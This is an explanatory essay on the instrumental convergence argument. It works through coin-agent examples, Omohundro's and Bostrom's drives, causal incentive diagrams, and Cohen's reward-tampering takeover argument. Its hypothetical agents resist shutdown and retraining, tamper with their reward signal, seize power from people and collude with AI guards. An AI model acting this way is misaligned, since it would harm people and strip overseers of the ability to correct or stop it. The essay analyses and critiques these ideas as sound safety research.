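# How an AI agent's goal determines whether it protects, expands or uses up a resource: the instrumental convergence argument

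## What is the instrumental convergence argument?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Writers on artificial intelligence developed it, mostly since the 2000s, to work out what a capable machine might do when nobody knows its exact goal.

A small example shows most of the reasoning. Suppose a software agent's score is the number of coins it holds on 31 December, and the coins are entries on a ledger kept by a network of computers. If the network fails before that date, the ledger is gone and the agent has no coins. Nobody told the agent to care about the network, but if it understands this dependence, its scoring rule alone gives it a reason to keep the network running.

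The way an agent is scored also determines which resources matter to it and whether it has reason to protect them, expand them or use them up. The coin agent needs the network to work on only one date. Doubling the network's size would not give the agent more coins, so it has no reason to enlarge the network unless the extra machines make a breakdown less likely. From 1 January, the network can fail without lowering the agent's score. Each coin adds to that score, so the agent has a reason to gather as many as it can. If its designers had scored it on dollars instead, it could sell every coin in November and would then have no reason to keep the network working.

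### Agents, goals and targets

An agent, in this literature, is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers; the coin agent's rule is simply to count coins. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

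EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The sum over all possible outcomes is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility. If the coin agent has 1,000 coins and the network has a 90 per cent chance of lasting until 31 December, the agent's expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0, or 900.

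A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. The coin agent's final goal is to have coins on 31 December. A working network is only an instrumental goal, so it doesn't appear in the agent's utility function. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives the example of plane passengers, who all have tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have a special urge to buy tickets.

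The agent's horizon is how far into the future outcomes count for it. Its discount rate is the yearly rate at which later outcomes count for less. At 10 per cent a year, a coin in ten years counts for about 0.39 of a coin today.

People use "target" for three things that can differ. It can mean the reward used in training, a number that the training program computes and uses to adjust the system. It can mean the goal a user gives in an instruction. Or it can mean the goal the system has learned, which is the quantity it uses to rank the outcomes of its actions. The instrumental convergence argument applies directly only to the learned goal. A well-trained assistant may have learned to do whatever the instruction asks, in which case the instruction is a good guide to the learned goal, but this needs to be checked.

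Suppose the coin agent's trainers rewarded it according to a balance recorded in a file, and its user then tells it to hold as many coins as possible on 31 December. The agent may have learned to pursue coins, or it may have learned to pursue a large number in the file. In the second case, the file is the resource that matters, and the agent can overwrite the number and let the network fail. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described the same distinction using a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it can increment the register without playing chess, but this shortcut doesn't work if its utility function is about games won in the world.

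The learned goal can also have a different time horizon from the intended one. In a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a system that comes to interpret "harmlessness" as including minimising harm in the distant future, which its designers may not have had in mind.

### From Minsky's machine to Bostrom's thesis

In an early thought experiment that makes the argument, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. To get more computing power, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, wiping out humanity in the process. People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research,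 traces it to him only "possibly".

Omohundro (2007) turned this sort of story into a general argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot, which he describes most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that future has very low utility and preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, stopping the roboticist permanently also becomes a subgoal, because the utility function puts no negative weight on murder. The robot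 also needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro groups two more sets of drives with these, towards efficiency and towards self-improvement. The robot uses resources once to get a better search algorithm and benefits for as long as it runs, so it gains more by finding one early. He also says such a system would move resources between its parts until a little more would add the same expected utility in each. It would therefore hold a resource only while no other use of it would do more for the goal, rather than hoard it.

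The argument's structure is clearest in a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), which reduces each drive to a conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means that you play no chess, then you should try to stay on. The conclusion depends on the second condition, a claim about the world that can be true for one goal and false for another. Omohundro grants that the logic fails for some "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, but considers these irrelevant to most real systems.

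In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis the form that most later authors quote. He began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant machine might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If goals can vary this freely, nobody can predict what a machine will do by assuming that it shares human aims. Its intermediate aims may still be predictable, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about those aims.

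In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom holds that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He then infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The breadth of that range has become a mathematical question, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the thesis but perhaps limited predictive use. Whether agents will pursue these things because they are useful is also open to dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer rob a bank to get it.

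Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. But nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom names five kinds of thing that many agents would have reason to pursue: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

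If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make the goal more likely by being around later to act on it. This gives it a reason to preserve itself now, even if it doesn't value its own survival. That reason can be limited, as it is for the coin agent. Coins already on the ledger stay there whether or not the agent is running, so its own operation matters only for the coins it would still have earned or guarded, while the network matters for all of them.

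Bostrom points out, however, that software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so a software agent need not attach much importance to any one body or running copy. Suppose three copies of the coin agent can each manage the account, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of still running in December. The chance that at least one survives is 99.9 per cent. With only two copies it is still 99 per cent, so the third has little reason to protect itself, whereas a sole copy has a strong reason to do so. Omohundro expects copies usually to preserve themselves anyway, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

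Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to act for them in the future if it still has them then. He calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. In some cases, however, an agent might have a reason to change its goals. It might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals, or drop part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

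Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection help an agent get more from what it has, the first by improving its thinking and the second by turning the same inputs into more of what it values. Bostrom qualifies both by noting that they have downsides. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

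Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, meaning an agent that reasons far better than any human, would keep acquiring resources beyond a modest level of wealth even if it had no rivals to outdo. He gives two reasons. First, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, including building backup systems and defences for whatever the agent already values. Second, acquiring more would take much less effort once the agent could build a spacecraft that repairs and reproduces itself. After one successful launch, the probe's descendants could continue the expansion, so even a small benefit would justify the effort. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the resources of other stars to compute better plans for that planet and to protect it.

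An agent may keep using resources even after it appears to have achieved its goal. Bostrom imagines an expected utility maximiser whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

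These conclusions depend heavily on extra resources being easy to acquire. In the paperclip case, Bostrom stipulates that acquiring more has no relevant downside for the agent, and in the case of the stars, he assumes technology that does not exist. He says that agents without such technology may often find it not worth investing anything in getting more resources. The same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power, since a latecomer may find everything already taken. The coin agent, like any present system, has to spend money or time, or take risks, to acquire extra resources.

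### The argument in five premises

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom sets out every step. Take an agent, its final goal, and some resource that it could keep or gain. The agent has an overall reason to do so if:

1. The goal reaches far enough into the future for the agent to secure the resource and then use it.
2. The resource raises what the agent can achieve, measured by the goal.
3. The agent knows this.
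4. The gain exceeds the cost, including the loss of whatever else the agent could have done instead.
5. Nothing else in the goal counts against keeping or gaining the resource strongly enough to outweigh the gain.

Carlsmith gives a similar set of conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. He groups them by whether they concern the AI's agency, motivation or incentives.

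A short time horizon can remove an agent's reason to acquire more resources. Carlsmith observes that extra computing power might in principle help an agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task, but the agent may not have time to break into the machines that could provide it. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes an agent that must fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world would help this agent only if it could do so in that time.

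A high discount rate has a similar effect, and Bostrom lists it among the reasons why even an unrivalled superintelligence might decline to develop some technology. Suppose an agent can give up one coin now to have two in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the two later coins are worth about 1.23 coins today, so the investment is worthwhile. At 10 per cent, they are worth only about 0.77, so it is not. The effect depends on the delay between investing and benefiting. Discounting does not by itself stop expansion at some later date. Bostrom shows this with the example of a probe launched 100 million years from now, for which discounting reduces the present value of the resources spent on the launch by the same factor as the present value of what the probe will bring back.

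The second premise fails when the agent has no use for the resource, which is another of Bostrom's reasons for not investing. A spare ledger network is worth nothing to the coin agent if it can never hold the agent's coins. A resource can even work against the agent's goal, as with Omohundro's agent that has the goal of turning itself off, for which every further hour of operation is a failure.

The third premise concerns what the agent knows. A conventional chess engine searches only over positions on the board, so no line of play it considers involves protecting its power cable. More generally, the Arbital entry says that a system will not recognise more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more resources. But the entry also describes how a system could come to seek computing power without ever working out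 why it is useful. If the system happens to do better whenever it has more computing power, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to that. The third premise therefore matters for an agent that reasons its way to a plan, but a lack of such knowledge is less reassuring in a system shaped by training.

Informal versions of the argument most often skip the fourth premise. In the earlier example, the coin agent has 1,000 coins and a network with a 90 per cent chance of lasting, so its expected utility is 900. Suppose it can pay c coins for repairs that raise the chance to 95 per cent. Its expected utility would then be 0.95 × (1,000 − c), which exceeds 900 only if c is below about 52.6. The agent should therefore pay 40 coins for the repairs but not 60, although the network is equally indispensable in both cases.

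A plan also has to be better than the agent's other options, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco and can buy a ticket for 20,000 dollars. Buying it is better than staying at home, but it is still a bad plan if another seller charges 400. When getting a resource involves theft or deception, Carlsmith thinks the comparison should include the chance of failure, the consequences of failure, what the agent must do along the way, and how well it could do without any of this. He thinks the classic arguments could leave out these details because they assumed a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent would have almost nothing to lose by taking over, so a slight benefit would be enough. If takeover is not easy, the benefit has to be weighed against all the other factors.

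The remaining possibility is that the agent also values something that counts against the resource. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this possibility as an objection to the argument that machines will resist being switched off. An agent may have several final goals, and respect for human preferences might be one of them. Staying on could help with one goal without helping with the whole set, so Thorstad argues that nobody can infer that the agent will resist without assuming which goals it has and how much each one weighs. The logic of the objection is correct. Omohundro already concedes the point with the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", but he treats the counteracting goal as something designers would have to add, while Thorstad asks why anyone should assume that it is missing.

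A penalty for ignoring shutdown requests only works if it is large enough. Suppose the coin agent's utility function subtracts 100 for ignoring a request to shut down, and the agent expects to gain 200 more coins by 31 December if it stays on. Ignoring the request gives it a net gain of 100, so it stays on. If the penalty were 300, it would have a net loss of 100 from ignoring the request, so it would shut down.

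## When does a goal give an agent a reason to protect what it depends on?

An agent has a reason to protect something only if the agent's actions can affect that thing and that thing can affect the agent's score. Researchers represent these conditions with a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the agent's decision, its utility (the score) and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences.

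Suppose the coin agent is deciding whether to pay for a second site, a separate group of computers that keeps its own copy of the ledger. One arrow runs from this decision to the network's survival, and another from the network's survival to the number of coins on 31 December. A third arrow runs directly from the decision to the number of coins, because the agent pays for the site in coins.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses the term "instrumental control incentive" for cases in which an agent can influence its utility through some variable, and gives a test that needs only the diagram. A path of arrows must lead from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. The network passes this test. In the paper's example, a system chooses which posts to show a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so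 the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. If its designers instead score it on the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions, the path disappears, because the posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them.

The path has to begin at the decision because an agent can depend on things it cannot influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that an earlier definition included events an agent could not feasibly bring about, and so overstated the incentives that shape its behaviour. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of a Mr Jones deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather because it affects his grass, but no arrow runs from his sprinkler to the weather. Similarly, the coin agent cannot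 prevent a storm that could flood its network, but it can prepare the network for one.

Everitt and colleagues also define the incentive without the diagram, by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has the incentive if the first copy affects the agent's utility.

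Suppose the agent has 100 coins, the network has a 0.9 chance of lasting until 31 December, and a second site costs 5 coins and raises that chance to 0.99. If the choice to pay affected only the network and the agent kept its 5 coins, its expected coins would rise from 90 to 99, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the network. It would have the same incentive if the site cost 20 coins, but it should not pay that much, because paying would leave it with 80 coins and reduce its expected coins from 90 to 79.2.

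The diagram is the same at either price. No agent that fits a diagram without a path has the incentive, but a path means only that some agent that fits the diagram has it. Another may not, for instance because the second site is in the same building and fails whenever the original does. The diagram also doesn't show whether the agent has a reason to protect the network or to bring it down. An agent that has bet money on the network's failure can have a diagram with the same arrows and a reason to bring the network down. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of how to measure an agent's degree of influence to future work.

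An incentive in the diagram may also have no effect on behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI agents, calls the diagram method descriptive and says that an incentive changes nothing unless it enters the agent's decision problem. If the coin agent's planning program never considers the network, the agent will not buy a second site, however low the price.

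### How much protection is worth paying for

At 5 coins, the second site is a good purchase. The agent keeps 95 coins with a probability of 0.99, so its expected coins are 0.99 × 95, or 94.05, compared with 90 if it does nothing. More generally, an agent with N coins that can pay c coins to raise the chance of survival from p to q should do so if

q × (N − c) > p × N, which means c < N × (1 − p/q)

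With these numbers, the agent should pay at most about 9.1 coins. This limit is proportional to the number of coins at stake. With 50 coins at stake, the agent should pay at most about 4.5, so it should turn down the same site at 5 coins. With 10,000 at stake, it should pay up to about 909.

The figure of 0.99 assumes that each site has a 10 per cent chance of failing and that the failures are independent, so the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. Suppose instead that the sites run the same software, and a fault that stops them both has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. If the original site's total risk is still 10 per cent, the second site raises the chance of survival only to about 0.947. The agent should then pay at most 5 coins, the price at which it gains nothing on average.

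### The same network with a different target

In this case the network, the odds and the price are the same, but the agent's score is the number of dollars it has on 31 December. Each coin sells for one dollar, less a 3 per cent fee. Selling everything today gives the agent 97 dollars for certain, which is more than the 94.05 dollars it can expect if it keeps its coins and pays for the second site. It therefore sells and abandons the network.

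Selling is a substitute for protection, so the chance to sell lowers the price at which protection is worthwhile. If the agent's score counts unsold coins at their market price, the agent should still choose a second site over selling if the site costs less than about 2 coins. If the score counts only cash, the agent has to pay the fee whenever it sells, so even a free second site would give it only 0.99 × 97, or about 96 dollars. Selling can also be expensive, because an agent that owns a large share of all the coins might push the price down. If coins count at their market price and selling would cost more than about 6 per cent of their value, the agent does better to keep them and pay the 5 coins for the second site.

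After selling, the agent depends instead on the bank that holds its dollars, so it has a reason to care whether the bank keeps working until 31 December. The figure of 97 is certain only if the bank does.

An agent scored on the coins it holds today should pay nothing for the second site. Paying would cut its score from 100 to 95, and the score doesn't depend on whether the network survives until December.

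The target could also be the balance that a screen displays on 31 December. If the agent can change the displayed number only through the ledger, it needs both the screen and the network. But if the agent can type in a number itself, the screen is like the balance file in the earlier example, and the agent has a reason to protect the screen, the screen's power supply and its own access to the keyboard instead of the network.

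This agent also loses nothing by spending its coins, because it can type in any balance it likes. In the original case, every coin the agent spent lowered its score, so it would pay no more than about 9.1. Here it should give all 100 coins for even a tiny increase in the chance that the screen will be working, unless it has a better use for them.

### When others already pay

All of this assumes nobody else is paying to protect the network. If other coin holders have already built the second site, the chance of survival is 0.99 even if the agent does nothing. By the same formula, a further site would then be worth less than one coin to the agent.

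The same thing can happen when nobody has paid yet. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 100 coins, the second site costs 5,000 coins, and partial funding buys a proportional part of the improvement. If every agent pays 5 coins, each can expect 94.05 coins, and if none pays, each can expect 90. But one agent's contribution raises the chance of survival by only 0.00009, which is worth about 0.009 coins to that agent, so each does better by keeping its 5 coins, whatever the others do. If they all keep their coins, which economists call free-riding, nobody builds the site, although they would all be better off with it.

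Each of these agents has a path from its decision through the network to its coins, so the diagram doesn't show the problem. The number of coins an agent holds matters much more. An agent with 60,000 coins should pay the full 5,000 if nobody else will, because paying raises its expected coins from 54,000 to 54,450.

Everitt and colleagues warn that applying a single-agent analysis to a group can mean treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed, even though others adapt. Suppose the 1,000 agents agree that each will pay only if all of them do. If an agent refuses, it will then lose the whole second site and its expected coins will fall from 94.05 to 90, so it has a reason to pay after all.

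### Protecting the reward signal

The agent with the screen resembles a possible failure in reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that bring more reward. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent trained this way would probably take control of whatever delivers its reward. Cohen explains the argument and its six assumptions in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

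He asks listeners to imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers hope the agent will make the world better to raise the number. But the agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward might be the number on the box, or it might be the number the camera reads. These would differ only if something came between the box and the camera, such as a card with another number on it.

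The paper's first assumption is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen compares the agent to a player who gets 50 rounds of one unfamiliar video game, then 50 of another, and has to use the early rounds of each to work out what earns points. He accepts that an agent could do some narrow tasks well without such reasoning, but doubts that it could do many of the tasks worth the most money that way.

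The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so looks for information when the benefits of having it outweigh the drawbacks of getting it. Cohen expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents like this. But this isn't inevitable, and he has designed an agent for which the assumption fails.

Third, the agent must not start out thinking that the box hypothesis is far more likely than the camera hypothesis. Cohen thinks this assumption would be false for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer running the program, and people who could interfere with it. But an agent that already needs a detailed understanding of computers and cameras for its work can represent the camera hypothesis with little added complexity.

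Fourth, the agent must be able to test which hypothesis is right without giving up much reward compared with what it expects to gain. Suppose the box normally shows 0.5, a card could show the camera a 1, and the agent gives up one full reward to run a test. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10 per cent chance and expects a million more rewards, the test is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000,000, or 50,000. If it gives that hypothesis one chance in a billion, the test is worth 0.0005 and the agent should not run it. The agent should also not run the test if it gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance but counts only its next five rewards, since the test is then worth 0.25. Cohen agrees that the argument fails for agents with such short horizons.

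If the agent holds up the card, it receives a reward of 1 and learns that the camera hypothesis is correct. It then has a reason to keep the card in place, but people who noticed would take the card away or switch the agent off. The fifth assumption is that an agent with enough different actions available probably has some way to gain the power to prevent this. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any winnable contest.

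The agent would also have to guard against accidents, such as Cohen's example of a comet. He imagines that it could raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it gets one reward an hour and a failure would lose them all, that improvement gains it about 7,900 rewards on average. The coin agent stops at 9.1 coins because the coins it uses for protection come out of its score, but using energy to defend a camera takes nothing from this agent's reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as the agent leaving them none. In The Decoder, an AI news site, Cohen and Hutter say that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

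### Objections and replies

Cohen argues that an agent that changed a number in its own memory would also have to secure the computer, because people could otherwise shut it down the next day. Cohen is responding to the idea that changing the number might be far easier than taking over the world.

One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent some cards during training and telling it that those rewards don't count, for example by pressing a button whenever a card is in place. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which still fits all the evidence. This version of the camera hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could make an agent dismiss the hypothesis.

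People might also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen answers that the more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for the guards too, and that they would have no reason to refuse. But this argument applies only to guards whose goals would lead them to seize control of their own rewards if they could.

The fifth assumption is hard to check, since large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen doesn't think an agent too weak to win would try something smaller, because people would shut it down for anything that looked bad, making tampering a poor way to get reward. If he is right, an agent that cares only about reward could behave well as long as people can stop it, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do later.

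Developers don't have to build agents with long horizons, and Cohen lists this among the reasons his assumptions could be false. But two prominent researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton, propose agents that learn mainly from their own experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and believe they know broadly how to make such agents follow human commands. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with them about the kind of agent that is coming but strongly disagrees that they have a solution.

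A deeper objection is that training an agent with rewards need not make it care about reward. Alex Turner argues this in the post *Reward is not the optimization target*. One of Cohen's interviewers compares training to dog breeding. A breeder who keeps choosing the best sheepdog in each litter may get dogs that love herding without ever learning that anyone was choosing them.

Cohen replies that an agent that faces one unfamiliar game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. He also thinks it very unlikely that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

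The first reply overlooks that a person can use the score to learn what a game is about and still have no interest in points from a broken scoreboard. If an agent like that held up the card and saw its reward go up, it would conclude only that the camera no longer showed what was on the box. Cohen would describe this agent as convinced that its reward comes from the box. He thinks that would take an enormous bias towards the box hypothesis, since the training data fit both hypotheses. The disagreement is therefore about the third assumption, and about which of the goals that fit its training a system will learn.

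The way many agents work makes this harder to predict. In a common design, one part (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) learns to estimate how much reward they will bring. *Reward Function Design* points out that such an agent generally judges a complicated plan by the critic's estimate, not by the reward itself. Training brings the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but they can differ in new ones, such as holding up a card for the first time, so the critic might or might not rate that plan highly.

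This design also shows that the path test can miss an incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world and get more reward, although no path from its action to the critic's score passes through the world. It does so because the critic has adapted to predict the reward.

Designers could also try to specify a different target. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent won't deceive itself in this way if its utility depends on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. In Cohen's example, the agent would judge a plan by the number it expects to be on the box, so it would gain nothing from a card. Hibbard treats corruption of the source of reward as a separate problem. For example, an agent whose utility depends on how satisfied people are could try to change the people. He proposes evaluating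 outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time.

Even an agent that places no value on reward could have a reason to interfere with it. During training, the rewards an agent receives can change its goals, and Bostrom argues, under the heading of goal-content integrity, that an agent has a reason to prevent such changes. If the coin agent expected a new round of training to make it care about dollars, it could keep its present goal by controlling the rewards it receives during that round. It would no longer have this reason to control them once training had ended.

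## When does a goal also give it a reason to acquire more?

An agent has a reason to acquire another unit of a resource as long as that unit would add more to its target than acquiring it would take away. An agent can therefore lack a reason to acquire more of a resource it cannot do without. The coin agent has nothing without the network, but if the network already works reliably, adding one more machine may not help the agent at all.

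Suppose the agent can rent machines until 31 December for 10 coins each and sell their computing time. It takes the best-paid work first, so the first machine earns 30 coins, the second 20, the third 12 and the fourth 6. The agent should rent three machines, for a total profit of 32 coins, because the fourth would lose it 4. If its target stayed the same but there were enough well-paid work for every machine to earn 30 coins, the agent would have a reason to rent every machine available.

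Whether a purchase is worthwhile also depends on the time left before the deadline. Suppose a machine costs 5 coins, earns one coin a month and has no resale value. An agent that buys it on 1 June earns 7 coins by 31 December, a gain of 2. An agent that buys it on 1 September earns only 4, a loss of 1. Omohundro expects agents to prefer acquiring resources early because they can use them for longer and because whoever reaches a resource first can keep others from using it.

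### Coins, enough coins or a larger network

An agent scored on how many coins it has, with no upper limit, seeks coins and anything it can use to earn or buy more. It enlarges the network only if doing so brings in coins or makes the ledger safer.

If the agent's score is the number of machines in the network on 31 December, enlarging the network is its final goal and coins are only a means. If machines cost 5 coins each, an agent with 100 coins ends the year with 20 machines and no coins. But if it can turn its 100 coins into 150 by November, it might hold on to them until then and buy 30 machines instead. Until November, nobody watching what this agent gathers could distinguish it from one that wants coins.

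The target could also be to hold at least 100 coins on 31 December, with a score of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is a saturating target, meaning that the score stops rising once the agent has a certain amount. An agent with 60 coins would raise its score by getting 40 more, but not by getting only 39 more. Once it has 100 coins and is certain to keep them, it has no reason to get another.

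### Why a limited target doesn't end acquisition

Agents are rarely certain of keeping what they have. If the agent has exactly 100 coins and the network has a 0.9 chance of lasting, its expected score is 0.9. The second site from the earlier calculation costs 5 coins and would raise that chance to 0.99, but buying it would leave the agent with 95 coins and a score of 0. If the agent first gets 5 more coins, it can buy the site and still have 100. It therefore has a reason to acquire coins beyond its target and spend them on protection.

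An agent that needs only 100 coins may also spend far more on protection than one that wants as many as possible. If each has 1,000 coins, the agent that wants as many as possible should pay at most about 91 for the second site. The agent that needs only 100 would pay up to 900, because it has no other use for those coins.

Now suppose the agent has plenty of coins, so its score depends only on whether the ledger survives. The ledger survives if at least one site is still working on 31 December, and each site independently fails with probability 0.1. With n sites, the chance that the ledger survives is 1 − 0.1ⁿ. The first site adds 0.9 to that chance, the second 0.09, the third 0.009 and the fourth 0.0009.

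If the designers subtract 0.001 from the agent's score for every site, the agent should stop at three. The third site adds nine times as much as the penalty takes away, and the fourth adds slightly less than the penalty. If the designers subtract only a millionth per site, the agent should stop at six. With no penalty, it never has a reason to stop, because every further site adds something to its score. The target is equally limited in all these cases, so the penalty is the reason the agent stops.

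With the shared software fault from the earlier example, the agent's chance of success could never rise above 0.95, however many identical sites it bought. It would have little reason to buy more of them and a stronger reason to look for sites that run different software. Omohundro similarly argues that because damage usually affects one place, an agent has a reason to spread copies of its data across several.

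Bostrom's agent that aims to make 32 paperclips, and goes on checking its work, is in the same position. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and each check independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding the mistake if there is one, after which the agent corrects it. The first check adds 0.009 to the chance that there are 32 paperclips, and the second adds 0.0009. If a check is worth doing only when it adds more than 0.001, the agent should check once. If checking uses up nothing and the agent has nothing better to do, it should keep going. Bostrom notes that, in standard models, information that will never affect a decision has no value, so an agent that could not replace a faulty paperclip would gain nothing by looking for one, unless its goal included being certain.

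*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a possible result that Bostrom calls "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense. The guide suggests that investing in infrastructure should be less valuable to an AI with a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to meet. But until its deadline, the coin agent still has a reason to take every free site it can get.

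The same guide quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. But the agent with free sites acquires its hundredth site for the same reason as its second, and needs no wish to dominate. Pinker's point that being smart is not the same as wanting something is stronger, because no amount of intelligence would give an agent a reason to buy the fourth site at a cost of 0.001.

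### A model with regions and resources

So far the agent has bought what it needed. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would take resources from a part of the world whose condition doesn't matter to it. They were responding partly to writers such as Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

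The paper's model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each always in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action returns a set of resources that may be smaller or larger than what went in. Resources can include energy, matter, and machines or techniques that make new actions possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

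The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the agent's utility function for that region. The agent chooses a plan that maximizes the total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every possible state of that region. It acts in such a region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

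A null action produces no new resources, although it may use some up or change the region. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at least one action is not null. A cheap lunch that needs no resources is a "free lunch". A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the rest of the universe if it uses only resources that the other regions are not using at the time.

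Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because panels take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition, however, requires each action to return what it used, so it excludes a plan that runs down the agent's energy for several steps before replacing it.

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that is indifferent to a region. If that region contains a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal plan, at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action there. To prove this, Benson-Tilsen and Soares take an optimal plan that gets nothing new from the region and add the cheap lunch to it. The lunch returns everything it borrows at each step, so the rest of the plan can stay the same, and the agent doesn't care what happens to the region. The new plan therefore has the same utility as the old one. Taking the resources is therefore one of the agent's best options,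 but leaving them alone may be equally good. A free lunch borrows nothing, so it is compatible with every plan, whatever the agent wants from the other regions.

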